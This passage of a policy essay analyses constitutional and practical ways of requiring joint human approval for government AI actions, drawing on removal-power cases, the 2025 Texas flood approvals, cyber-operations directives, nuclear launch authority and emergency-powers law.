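A law against the records request would place it among the forbidden actions. The administration might then argue that the president alone controls investigations, citing *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Court described the executive's authority over whom to investigate and prosecute as exclusive. But Congress has long regulated how officials obtain and use information. A 1998 tax law makes it a crime for the president to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer. A ban on using AI to search for offences by political opponents would resemble that law and wouldn't need a key-holder.

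Jackson's categories do not settle which powers are exclusive. As Sotomayor noted, Jackson's only example of a president whose power was at its lowest ebb was *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has now overruled.

### Nine designs

The table applies these cases to nine ways of checking government AI.

| Design | Likely lawful? | Main authority | What the president can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
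| A congressional committee must approve each action | No | *Chadha*; the airports case | Ignore a refusal, at some political cost |
| The Comptroller General must approve | No, but may audit and report | *Bowsher* | Resist requests for records and dispute the findings |
| An AI commission protected from dismissal must approve | Probably not, but it might be able to investigate and report | *Slaughter* | Dismiss the members if the protection fails |
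| A judge must approve | Yes for searches under a legal standard; probably not for general policy | Article III of the Constitution; warrant practice | Appeal, or claim exclusive power, but not dismiss the judge |
| Two executive officials must approve | Yes | Congress's power to organise agencies, or the president's own authority | Dismiss and replace them; revoke the rule if it is only an executive order |
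| Congress attaches a condition to funding | Usually, unless it requires a committee's consent or invades an exclusive power | Congress's power over spending | Veto the bill, or look for other lawful funds |
| Officials must report to Congress and wait | Usually | *Chadha*, which distinguished such rules from vetoes | Proceed after the wait and veto any law against the action |
| A commission needs a quorum or supermajority | Probably | Congress's power to set procedures | Dismiss members, perhaps leaving too few to approve anything |
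| A statute approves one deployment | Yes | The ordinary process for making laws; *Youngstown* | Veto the statute, or later veto its repeal |

Congress's power to protect a commission may depend on what the commission does. In *Slaughter*, Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may merely help Congress legislate. Congress might therefore be able to protect commissioners who inspect an AI system's logs and report what they find. Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", so commissioners with a veto could argue that they do not exercise executive power because they supervise only the government. This argument is weak, because vetoing the work of the president's staff interferes with the president more directly than fining a company does.

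Putting an AI regulator in one of Congress's own agencies would not clearly exempt it from the *Slaughter* rule. Gibson Dunn's client alert *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that such agencies may escape the rule, though Roberts's example was the Federal Reserve. Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress, is testing this by arguing that the acting librarian could not dismiss her because she is a legislative official, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). But a dissenting appeals judge called the library's copyright regulation part of the executive branch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*.

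On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Perlmutter keep her job while the case continued, but it did not rule on the merits. The appeal's briefing schedule ran until 30 October (Gibson, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *Perlmutter v. Blanche*). If the dissenting judge is right, where an AI regulator sits within the government would not protect it. Even if Perlmutter is right, *Bowsher* could prevent Congress from giving executive work to an official it controls.

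Congress could instead give the key to an inferior officer who is protected from dismissal, as the *Comans* ruling allows. But officers count as inferior only if a superior supervises their work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that certain patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because nobody else in the executive could review their decisions. The Court's remedy was to let their superior review them. A key-holder below the top rank can therefore probably have either protection from dismissal or final authority, but not both. Even without final authority, a protected official could refuse in writing and make the superior override the refusal in their own name.

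That protection may be hard to enforce. Federal employees usually must take complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss. Baker and colleagues report that the board's two remaining members have ruled that they have no jurisdiction over the removal of anyone an agency can describe as an inferior officer. *Cook* helps officials who reach a court, because it confirms that judges can sometimes keep an officer in place while a case continues. Without such an order, the replacement could approve the AI search long before the dismissed official won the case.

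A judge is a better choice to approve or refuse the records request. Presidents cannot dismiss ordinary federal judges, and judges already decide whether police have enough evidence for a warrant. If the government already holds the files lawfully, the Constitution might not require a warrant to search them again, but Congress could still require a court order. In 2018 it required the FBI to get a similar order before reading certain communications the government had already collected, if the FBI wanted them for an ordinary criminal investigation. Congress would also have to write a legal test, such as whether specific facts give reason to suspect each person named. Federal judges decide legal disputes, so they could not take charge of deciding which flooded town gets rescue boats.

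Voting rules could give the president's opponents a say without protecting anyone from dismissal, an option raised in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party and two from the opposition, and needs four votes to approve an action, so at least one opposition member must agree. If the president dismisses both opposition members, the remaining three cannot approve anything. But if the law instead requires four-fifths of the members in office, those three can approve the action alone. Hamilton saw the same difference between counting all senators and counting only those present.

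The Senate would gain influence too, because it could refuse to confirm compliant replacements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules, but warns that supermajority rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. The Court's present majority might also object to letting the president's opponents veto the work of the president's staff, because this would resemble the executive councils that Roberts criticised.

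Committees can have more influence over spending than *Chadha* suggests. Congress still passes laws that require a committee's approval before an agency moves money, although presidents say these clauses do not bind them. In 1984 NASA's administrator offered to follow such a rule informally because the agency wanted to keep flexibility in its spending. A committee could influence an agency's use of AI in the same way, as long as the agency cared about next year's budget.

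Requiring the president to report an action to Congress and wait before taking it gives Congress time to object, but the president can veto any law blocking the action. The requirement may also be hard to enforce. In September 2025 a federal judge found that President Trump had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

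The veto also makes powers easier to grant than to withdraw. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch described a "ratchet effect", in which Congress hands over a power by a simple majority and then needs a veto-proof majority to take it back. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain a veto. A statute approving one AI deployment, as O'Keefe proposes, could avoid this by expiring after two years. The president would then need a new law to keep using the system, and a veto could not extend the approval.

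### A key-holder whom the president can dismiss

After *Slaughter*, the president will be able to dismiss nearly all of the most senior key-holders in the executive, which makes them a much weaker check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each key-holder independently approves 30% of abusive requests. If the president can dismiss one who refuses and try up to two replacements, the effect is the same as a rule that lets any one of three people approve. The chance of approval rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The real chance would probably be higher, because the president would choose replacements who seemed likely to agree.

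The threat of dismissal can also weaken a check even if no one is dismissed, because frightened key-holders are likely to approve abusive requests more often. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation. In a 2024 survey with different wording, 72% believed that they could. Bednar blames the decline in morale on the administration's broader treatment of the civil service, not on *Slaughter* itself.

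Such a check can still be worth having. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals did not stop the dismissal, but they helped turn it into a national scandal. Nixon had to accept another special prosecutor within two weeks and resigned the following August.

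A signature requirement can create similar obstacles. The president has to find someone willing to sign, and that person lacks the immunity from prosecution that the Court gave former presidents in 2024 for many official acts, though a pardon could remove the risk of federal charges. Replacing an official who refuses to sign also takes time, which matters if an election or a court hearing is near. These obstacles disappear if the president can have an obedient AI agent sign instead, so Congress would have to require the signature of a named human official.

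Two signatures would also still guard against abuse below the president, since a rogue department head cannot dismiss a key-holder in another department.

### The case for these rules and against them

Unelected officials can abuse their independence. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years over an alleged hazard. An administrative judge sided with the company, but the commission cancelled the ruling before eventually dropping the case. The example does not show, however, that a president would have stopped the case.

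Roberts adds that agencies protected from the president are still subject to political pressure. He quotes a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, wrote that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them. He also sees no clear limit to such protection. If Congress could protect the FTC, he asks in effect, why not the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department? The rule against legislative vetoes has a similar justification. A committee chair with a key to government AI could trade approvals for favours, and most of the people affected could not vote that chair out.

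White's dissent in *Chadha* contains the best reply. Without the legislative veto, he argued, Congress must either refuse to delegate a power and write detailed laws for every situation, or hand the power over and lose control of it. *Slaughter* makes the choice harder, because Congress can no longer give such powers to commissioners protected from the president. Sotomayor argued that Congress created many agencies on the understanding that they would be independent, and that the Court had ended their independence but left them their powers.

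Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but shared part of this worry. He wrote that a company out of favour with the president might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from another and prosecution for a new crime defined by a third. He wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to the executive. Those limits would leave a president with fewer powers to exercise through AI, but they would not determine who approves the use of the remaining powers.

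There is also some evidence against the claim that presidential control makes government work better. Bednar cites research suggesting that an administration's success depends more on its agencies' capacity than on its control over them, and that the public does not see presidential control as promoting accountability. These findings concern human agencies and may predict little about an executive staffed largely by AI, because AI could add capacity and control at once.

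Restoring *Humphrey's Executor* would not make every key-holder protected from removal lawful. Sotomayor accepted that courts could still strike down a law that kept the president from carrying out constitutional duties in areas such as war and foreign affairs. On her view, a protected commission with a veto over the military's response to an attack on the power grid might be unconstitutional. One that could refuse a search of opposition politicians' records would be more likely to survive a challenge.

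## How much time joint approval costs in a crisis

Even if the Constitution allows a second key-holder for the grid request, the attacker may shut off the power before that person answers the phone. A crisis response has five steps, and each takes time. A person or a monitoring system has to detect the problem. Officials then have to reach the key-holders, who may be asleep or on a plane, and tell them enough to judge the request. The key-holders have to decide, and then someone has to send the order to the people or machines that will carry it out.

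Joint approval mainly affects the time taken by the three steps between noticing an attack and transmitting an order. It doesn't change how long noticing takes, and it barely changes transmission time. The effect on the three middle steps depends heavily on whether officials contact the key-holders one after another or all at once.

### The arithmetic of waiting for several people

Suppose each key-holder takes 30 minutes on average to answer, including the time to reach and inform them, and that these times follow an exponential distribution. Most people then answer fairly soon and a few take hours. Under this distribution, someone who has not answered after 20 minutes will still take another 30 on average.

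If officials ask three people in turn, the average wait for all three answers is 90 minutes. If they ask all three at once, the first answer comes after an average of 30/3 = 10 minutes, the second 30/2 = 15 minutes later, and the third 30 minutes after that. The first two answers therefore take an average of 25 minutes, and all three take 55. If officials ask five people at once, the first two answers take an average of 30/5 + 30/4 = 13.5 minutes.

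| Approval rule | Average wait | Chance of approval within 10 minutes | Chance of approval within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named official | 30 minutes | 28% | 86% |
| Three officials in sequence | 90 minutes | 0.5% | 32% |
| All three, asked at once | 55 minutes | 2% | 65% |
| Any two of three | 25 minutes | 20% | 95% |
| Any three of five | 23.5 minutes | 14% | 98% |
| Any two of five | 13.5 minutes | 44% | 99.9% |

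Joint approval by two of three officials can therefore be faster on average than approval by one named official, because two quick officials can approve without waiting for a slow one. But its main advantage is avoiding very long waits. If officials have only 10 minutes, one named official is more likely to answer in time than two of three. The records request has no deadline, so even the slowest rule in the table would do no harm.

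Adding spare key-holders saves time but can weaken the check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each key-holder wrongly approves 30% of abusive requests. Requiring approval from any two of five key-holders would let 47% of abusive requests through, compared with 30% for a single official. Requiring any three of five would let only 16% through and would still be faster on average than waiting for one official.

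These results assume that officials ask everyone at once, that the key-holders are willing to approve, and that their response times vary. Each refusal would mean waiting for someone else, and if everyone took exactly 30 minutes, asking more people would save no time. If each key-holder spent 10 of the 30 minutes reading a briefing that nobody could shorten, and only the other 20 varied, getting approval from two of three key-holders would take about 27 minutes, and from two of five it would take 19.

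The assumption most likely to fail in a real emergency is that each key-holder's delay is independent of the others'. An attack that brings down the phone network delays all five key-holders together, and five officials at the same summit may be no easier to reach than one. Spreading them across different places and communication systems would help. The key-holders must also have time to deal with the request, which was a problem in Texas in 2025.

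### The Texas floods of 2025

On 11 June 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered that she personally approve every grant or contract above $100,000 in her department. The department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which can spend billions of dollars on one disaster. Flash floods struck central Texas on 4 July and killed 138 people.

FEMA would normally have moved search and rescue teams close to the disaster before Texas asked for them, but this time its officials found that they needed Noem's approval first. She gave it on Monday 7 July, more than 72 hours after the flooding began, according to Cohen and Williams in *FEMA’s response to Texas flood slowed by Noem’s cost controls*. Texas had also requested aerial images to help the searchers, and the contract for those had to wait for her approval too.

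The department replied that Noem had not needed to authorise FEMA's teams at first because the department was using other rescuers, and that she approved FEMA's requests as the need arose. The Coast Guard and Customs and Border Protection did help, and Texas had more than 2,100 people from 20 state agencies at work, so it is hard to know whether sending FEMA's teams earlier would have saved anyone.

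The effect on FEMA's helpline is clearer. Funding for the private companies that staffed it lapsed on 5 July. From 6 to 10 July, FEMA answered just over 15,000 of about 55,000 calls from survivors, according to the call logs in NPR's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood response*. After Hurricane Helene the previous year, it answered about 50% to 70% of calls. Contrary to the logs, a FEMA spokesperson said the agency had responded to every caller "swiftly and efficiently".

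The final decision seems to have taken only hours. On 10 July FEMA's acting head, David Richardson, sent Noem a memo asking her to fund at least one of the companies, and funding for all of them came through late that day. NPR could not establish when Richardson or Noem learned of the lapse. Most of the delay may therefore have come from getting the request to the person who could approve it.

The department's spokeswoman said Noem reviewed all contracts within 24 hours. In a March 2026 report, Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee found that approved requests took three weeks on average, and those for the Texas floods took 12 days. Both claims could be true if most requests spent that time waiting to reach her. Several political appointees had to sign a routing sheet first, according to a ProPublica article quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Noem’s Spending Reviews Have Delayed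 Disaster Aid* (2026).

The Senate staff used an internal tracker from whistleblowers, which listed 1,062 requests up to 8 September 2025. Noem had approved only about 13% of them by then, so the average wait could turn out longer than three weeks. But the staff counted some requests approved in only six days as delayed, and FEMA's older reviews still applied, so the new rule didn't cause all of the waiting.

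The volume of requests alone could have caused a bottleneck. The tracker covers about 90 days, so FEMA was sending roughly 12 requests a day. In a simple queue model with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time to approval, in days, is 1 divided by the difference between the reviewer's daily capacity and the number of requests that arrive each day. A reviewer who can handle 24 requests a day takes an average of two hours to clear each one, including the wait. One who can handle 13 takes a full day on average, and one who can handle only 12 falls further and further behind. AI agents could send requests much faster than FEMA's staff did.

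All this delay came from one chain of command, since no court, congressional committee or other department had to agree. Under earlier administrations, FEMA's head could approve large sums. Letting either the FEMA head or Noem sign would have ended the dependence on her while keeping some control over spending.

The rule also gave officials a reason to avoid it. The Senate staff cite reports that the number of contracts worth $99,999 rose sharply. Noem's favour also became more valuable because everyone had to wait for her approval. The staff cite reports that she sped up more than $11 million for a pier in Naples, Florida, after a major donor contacted her.

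President Trump fired Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, ended the rule on 1 April, when about $2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money was awaiting approval, according to the Associated Press' *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). The money may not have gone out at once, because a government shutdown was also holding up the department's funds.

### Cyber operations before and after 2018

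The federal government has also tried to save time by reducing the number of parties that must approve an action. *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a directive Barack Obama approved in 2012 and usually called PPD-20, required agencies to coordinate their cyber operations with one another, including, where appropriate, the departments of State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. Policy disputes could go to increasingly senior committees. The president also had to specifically approve any operation reasonably likely to cause "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States.

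Some of this slowness was deliberate. Warner, in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, quotes a White House summary of PPD-20 on "exercising restraint in dealing with the threats we face". Under the directive, officials were to prefer network defence and law enforcement to attacks on other people's computers.

PPD-20's approval rules did not apply to network defence, meaning work that a network's owner does, or consents to, to protect it. Cutting an intruder off from an American power company's controls, with the company's consent, would normally count as network defence. Most of the delay that people associate with cyber operations affects those that break into or disrupt someone else's network, so it need not affect the grid request.

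Even when an action normally needed the president's prior approval, the defence secretary could proceed without it if an attack was imminent or under way and there was no time to ask. The action had to be nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to cause significant consequences. The secretary had to consult other departments first if practicable, inform them afterwards if not, and report to the president as soon as feasible.

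In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with a memorandum called NSPM-13. It let the Defense Department and its Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. In 2019 Grant Schneider, the federal government's chief information security officer, said the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. His statement is weak evidence of how much time the change saved, because he worked for the administration that made it, and it doesn't show whether the faster decisions were as good.

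Congress had less chance to judge NSPM-13 because its members did not see the memorandum for more than a year, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. Showing Congress the rules in 2018 would not have slowed any operation, so the need for speed cannot justify withholding them. The Biden administration later began its own review of the memorandum.

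A new programme has brought back a form of shared control for some operations. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a White House memorandum from August 2026, lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. Each must coordinate with the other before approving operations by their own department's personnel. The procedures must also require the directors to review every proposed operation and give the company written approval before it acts.

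The memorandum is unclear on whether one director can block an operation the other wants, though both ultimately answer to the president. Neither can approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The law firm Wiley's client alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* finds that the approval process resembles NSPM-13 in many respects. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the government immediately, but this does not permit it to counterattack.

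### Nuclear launch

Nuclear retaliation is the strongest case for not requiring a second person's approval. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or any military leader. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." It also reports that a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time.

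According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the president has less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack, and the military keeps the other steps short. Satellites detect a launch almost instantly, and the president could hear of it within minutes. Radar may confirm the attack about 10 minutes after launch. Advisers join an emergency call, and the president chooses from a book of strike plans that staff and lawyers have already reviewed, or asks for a new one if there is time. The Pentagon's command centre can send the order within a minute, and land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after crews receive it.

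The military does use joint approval further down the chain of command. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each, and any two crews can launch the missiles. One rogue crew therefore cannot launch them alone, but an authorised launch will still go ahead if three crews refuse or are dead.

Speed was not the original reason for giving the president sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle traces that authority to Harry Truman, who had little part in planning the first atomic bombings and took control of further use in August 1945. A policy document set out the president's authority in 1948, before the United States or the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles.

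Nor does speed justify sole authority in every case. If the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, with no attack on the way, there may be hours or days to consult others. Several proposals would add key-holders only for such cases:

- Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike.
- Representative Scott Peters would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal.
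- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would require the defence secretary to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Each could appoint someone else to do it.

Another bill would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war, the Congressional Research Service reports. It would not add a veto.

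Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue over whether an attack had begun, which would delay the response and could weaken deterrence. A second key-holder might be dead or out of reach, and one appointed by the president might be a weak check. Giving unelected officials a veto over the commander in chief may also be unconstitutional. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system for controlling nuclear weapons, but she treats this as a reason to eliminate them.

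The objection that an official might be missing is weaker than the others, because a list of substitutes would deal with it, and Betts and Waxman already allow for substitutes. But substitutes would not make the president's appointees independent, and no list can settle in advance whether an ambiguous radar signal counts as an attack.

Officials have sometimes tried to add another approver informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the most senior military officer, asked officers to call him about any nuclear order. Neither man had a legal veto, so officers might not have waited for them. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle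 that officers would question an unexplained order and must refuse an illegal one. But the crews who turn the keys know too little about the reasons for an order to judge it.

Former Defense Secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina would give the president more time rather than require more people to approve a launch. They would take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option to launch them on warning of an attack. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart and that rival countries might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis.

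Acting fast on a warning is also risky, because the warning may be false. In 2018 a Hawaii state employee mistakenly alerted residents to an incoming missile. The employee's agency took 38 minutes to text a correction, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military had detected no launch, but a similar mistake during a war could be harder to dismiss.

### When only rules set in advance can work

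Some AI operations could finish before anyone reached the first key-holder. In Rozenshtein's scenario of a probe of the power grid, the American counterattack takes three minutes. With the 30-minute average used above, one named official would have about a 10% chance of answering in that time, and the chance that at least two of five would approve is about 7%. Officers on duty day and night could respond much faster. But the AI in the scenario chooses its response in less than a second, so even they would have no time to think.

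People can control such a decision only by writing the rules beforehand. In a 2018 piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Borghard and Lonergan called for Cyber Command to have standing rules of engagement for responding to attacks. They expected such rules to ease worries about escalation, civilian oversight and coordination between agencies. PPD-20 similarly asked officials to record the reasons for their policy decisions, so that later proposals with the same risks could follow them.

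Rules written in advance may not fit what happens. Kehler used to give his staff scenarios that their nuclear plans did not cover, because he thought planners took comfort in preparing for the events they expected. An AI system following an old rule could respond very quickly to the wrong problem. The rule therefore needs to state not only which targets the system may hit and how much damage it may cause, but also what the system must do in cases the rule does not cover.

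Rozenshtein's scenario also combines two decisions, blocking the intruder and counterattacking, that do not need the same speed. The AI rejects blocking because it would work only temporarily. It then disables the foreign military's air defences and communications and destabilises the attackers' power grids. It does this after estimating a 99.7% probability that the probe is reconnaissance for a future attack. Even if such estimates are accurate, 3 in every 1,000 would be wrong, and a mistaken counterattack could start a war.

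Under PPD-20, a counterattack like this would almost certainly have needed the president's approval, because its likely consequences were too serious for the emergency exception. A temporary block might allow time to get it. Officials could authorise the AI in advance to block an intruder at once, while requiring people to approve any attack on foreign networks. If the block held for an hour, there would be a 95% chance that at least two of the three key-holders would approve a justified counterattack in time, on the assumptions in the table.

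## How emergency laws suspend checks, and with what results

Governments wrote rules for crises long before they had AI. An emergency law specifies in advance which checks will lapse in a crisis, so that officials do not have to negotiate this during one. About 70% of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War and about 90% by 2000, according to Voigt (2021) in *Contracting for Catastrophe*. Every such law has to set out who declares the emergency, who must consent, which powers the declaration makes available and how the emergency ends.

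In many countries, the head of state can declare an emergency and then suspend some or all constitutional rights. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents instead get most of their emergency powers from Congress. Congress therefore largely chooses which checks a declaration removes. It could make the same choice for government AI, for example by letting one official approve actions that normally need approval from two.

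### The National Emergencies Act

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency without anyone else's consent but must give public notice. The Act itself grants no powers. Those come from other statutes, on matters as minor as the disposal of garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counts nearly 100 provisions with no meaningful condition beyond the declaration.

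An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Congress could originally end one by a concurrent resolution of both houses, which does not need the president's signature. Since *Chadha*, Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218.

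In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and he vetoed that too.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026, of which at least 47 were still in force. Fifteen of those dated from before 2010, and the oldest, concerning Iran, dated from November 1979. The list shows only one that Congress ended, the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, through a resolution that President Biden signed. The requirement to renew emergencies each year has also had little effect. Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 before the president renewed it.

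Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, but any of them would trigger a law that waived joint approval for AI "during a national emergency". Such a waiver would have applied every day since 14 November 1979. A separate emergency over malicious cyber activity has been in force since April 2015, so the grid request would arrive in that emergency's twelfth year. A waiver would be safer if it depended on facts about the particular request, such as whether an intruder is in the grid's controls.

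Declarations have also become more frequent. Between 1981 and the start of 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in his first month back in office, according to The Spokesman-Review. One, declared on his first day, concerned insufficient energy production. Diamond objects that agencies used that declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews while the administration obstructed wind power, which makes little sense in a shortage.

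Courts seldom ask whether an emergency is real. They often treat this as a "political question", meaning one for the elected branches. Diamond wants judges to examine emergency claims more closely when an administration has a record of declaring dubious emergencies, for example by holding evidentiary hearings and letting challengers obtain more government documents.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

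Judges are more willing to decide which powers an emergency gives the president. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies when a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports, at least 10% on imports from all trading partners and, for a time, 145% on most Chinese goods.

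In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice Roberts replied that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so explicitly and sets strict limits. He and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

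The dissenters found it illogical that a president could ban all imports from a country but not take the "far more modest step" of taxing them, as The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* reports.

The ruling ended the tariffs but not the emergencies declared to justify them. The Brennan Center lists an order from the day of the ruling that ended tariff actions, and a notice a month later in which Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits.

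Congress could list the AI checks that officials may skip in an emergency. Courts would probably enforce the list, because that is ordinary work for them, but they would be much less likely to enforce a requirement that the emergency be genuine.

### The 60-day clock for military force

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president is supposed to stop fighting a war if Congress does nothing, whereas the president can renew a national emergency indefinitely unless Congress acts. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must end their use within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

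Presidents of both parties have found ways around the War Powers Act's time limit. President Clinton's air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and President Obama's over Libya also passed the limit, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*. Obama's administration argued that limited, low-risk air strikes did not count as "hostilities".

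Trump read the law another way during the 2026 war with Iran. The strikes began on 28 February, and his report on 2 March set a deadline of 1 May. On that day he told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire began on 7 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, finds this hard to accept, because the law also covers situations in which fighting is imminent. US forces were blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April they had fired on an Iranian vessel to disable its engine.

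The War Powers Resolution also lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, although *Chadha* makes it doubtful that such an order binds the president. In June 2026 both houses passed such a resolution for the first time since 1973, to halt the Iran war, with a Senate vote of 50–48 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The White House said the measure had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). In September the Senate rejected another resolution on the war (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*).

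Anderson still thinks the deadline has some effect. Presidents have changed the pace and scope of operations to appear to comply. Judges have dismissed lawsuits over the deadline, but most left open the possibility of stepping in if a president clearly defied the will of Congress.

A time limit on an AI system could be firmer than this if it were enforced by an access credential that expires, because lawyers couldn't dispute the expiry the way they can argue for years about what counts as hostilities. The limit would still fail if the officials it restrains could issue themselves a new credential.

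### Ackerman's rising majorities

Some reformers want to reverse the default in the National Emergencies Act, so that an emergency would end within weeks unless Congress voted to continue it. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to begin enacting limits. Diamond supports reform but expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, would go further and require larger majorities the longer an emergency lasts, up to a limit of 80%. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed letting the president act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's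 constitution has a milder rule: a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once, and later extensions need 60%.

The table shows how the rule shifts power in a Senate where all 100 members vote, leaving aside the vice president's casting vote.

| Rule | Senators needed to continue an emergency | Senators who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, if the president wants to continue | 34 | 67 |
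| Ackerman, first vote | 51 | 50 |
| Ackerman, second vote | 60 | 41 |
| Ackerman, third vote | 70 | 31 |
| Ackerman, later votes | 80 | 21 |

Ackerman wanted emergency powers to expire before people came to see them as normal. If a threat lasted, Congress could deal with it through ordinary legislation. But his rule, which would require Congress to renew each emergency every two months, would eventually let 21 senators end a justified emergency, or threaten to end it to win an unrelated concession. Renewing all 47 current emergencies on that schedule would require 282 votes a year in each house, although Ackerman designed the rule for major terrorist attacks rather than routine sanctions.

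A similar rule could work for AI powers that officials need quickly and might keep too long. After a flood, one official could lift the normal limits on payments for a day, three of five key-holders could extend this for a week, and four of five could extend it for a month. The rule would not help with the records request, because an AI system could finish the search on the first day, while one official had sole control.

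### Posner and Vermeule's case against legal limits

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that any such scheme would work. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for security and that an emergency changes the best balance. In their view, the executive is better placed to find the new balance because it knows more than judges and legislators and can act faster and in secret. Fear can distort the executive's judgement, but also that of judges and legislators. They therefore want courts and Congress to defer to the executive until the emergency has passed.

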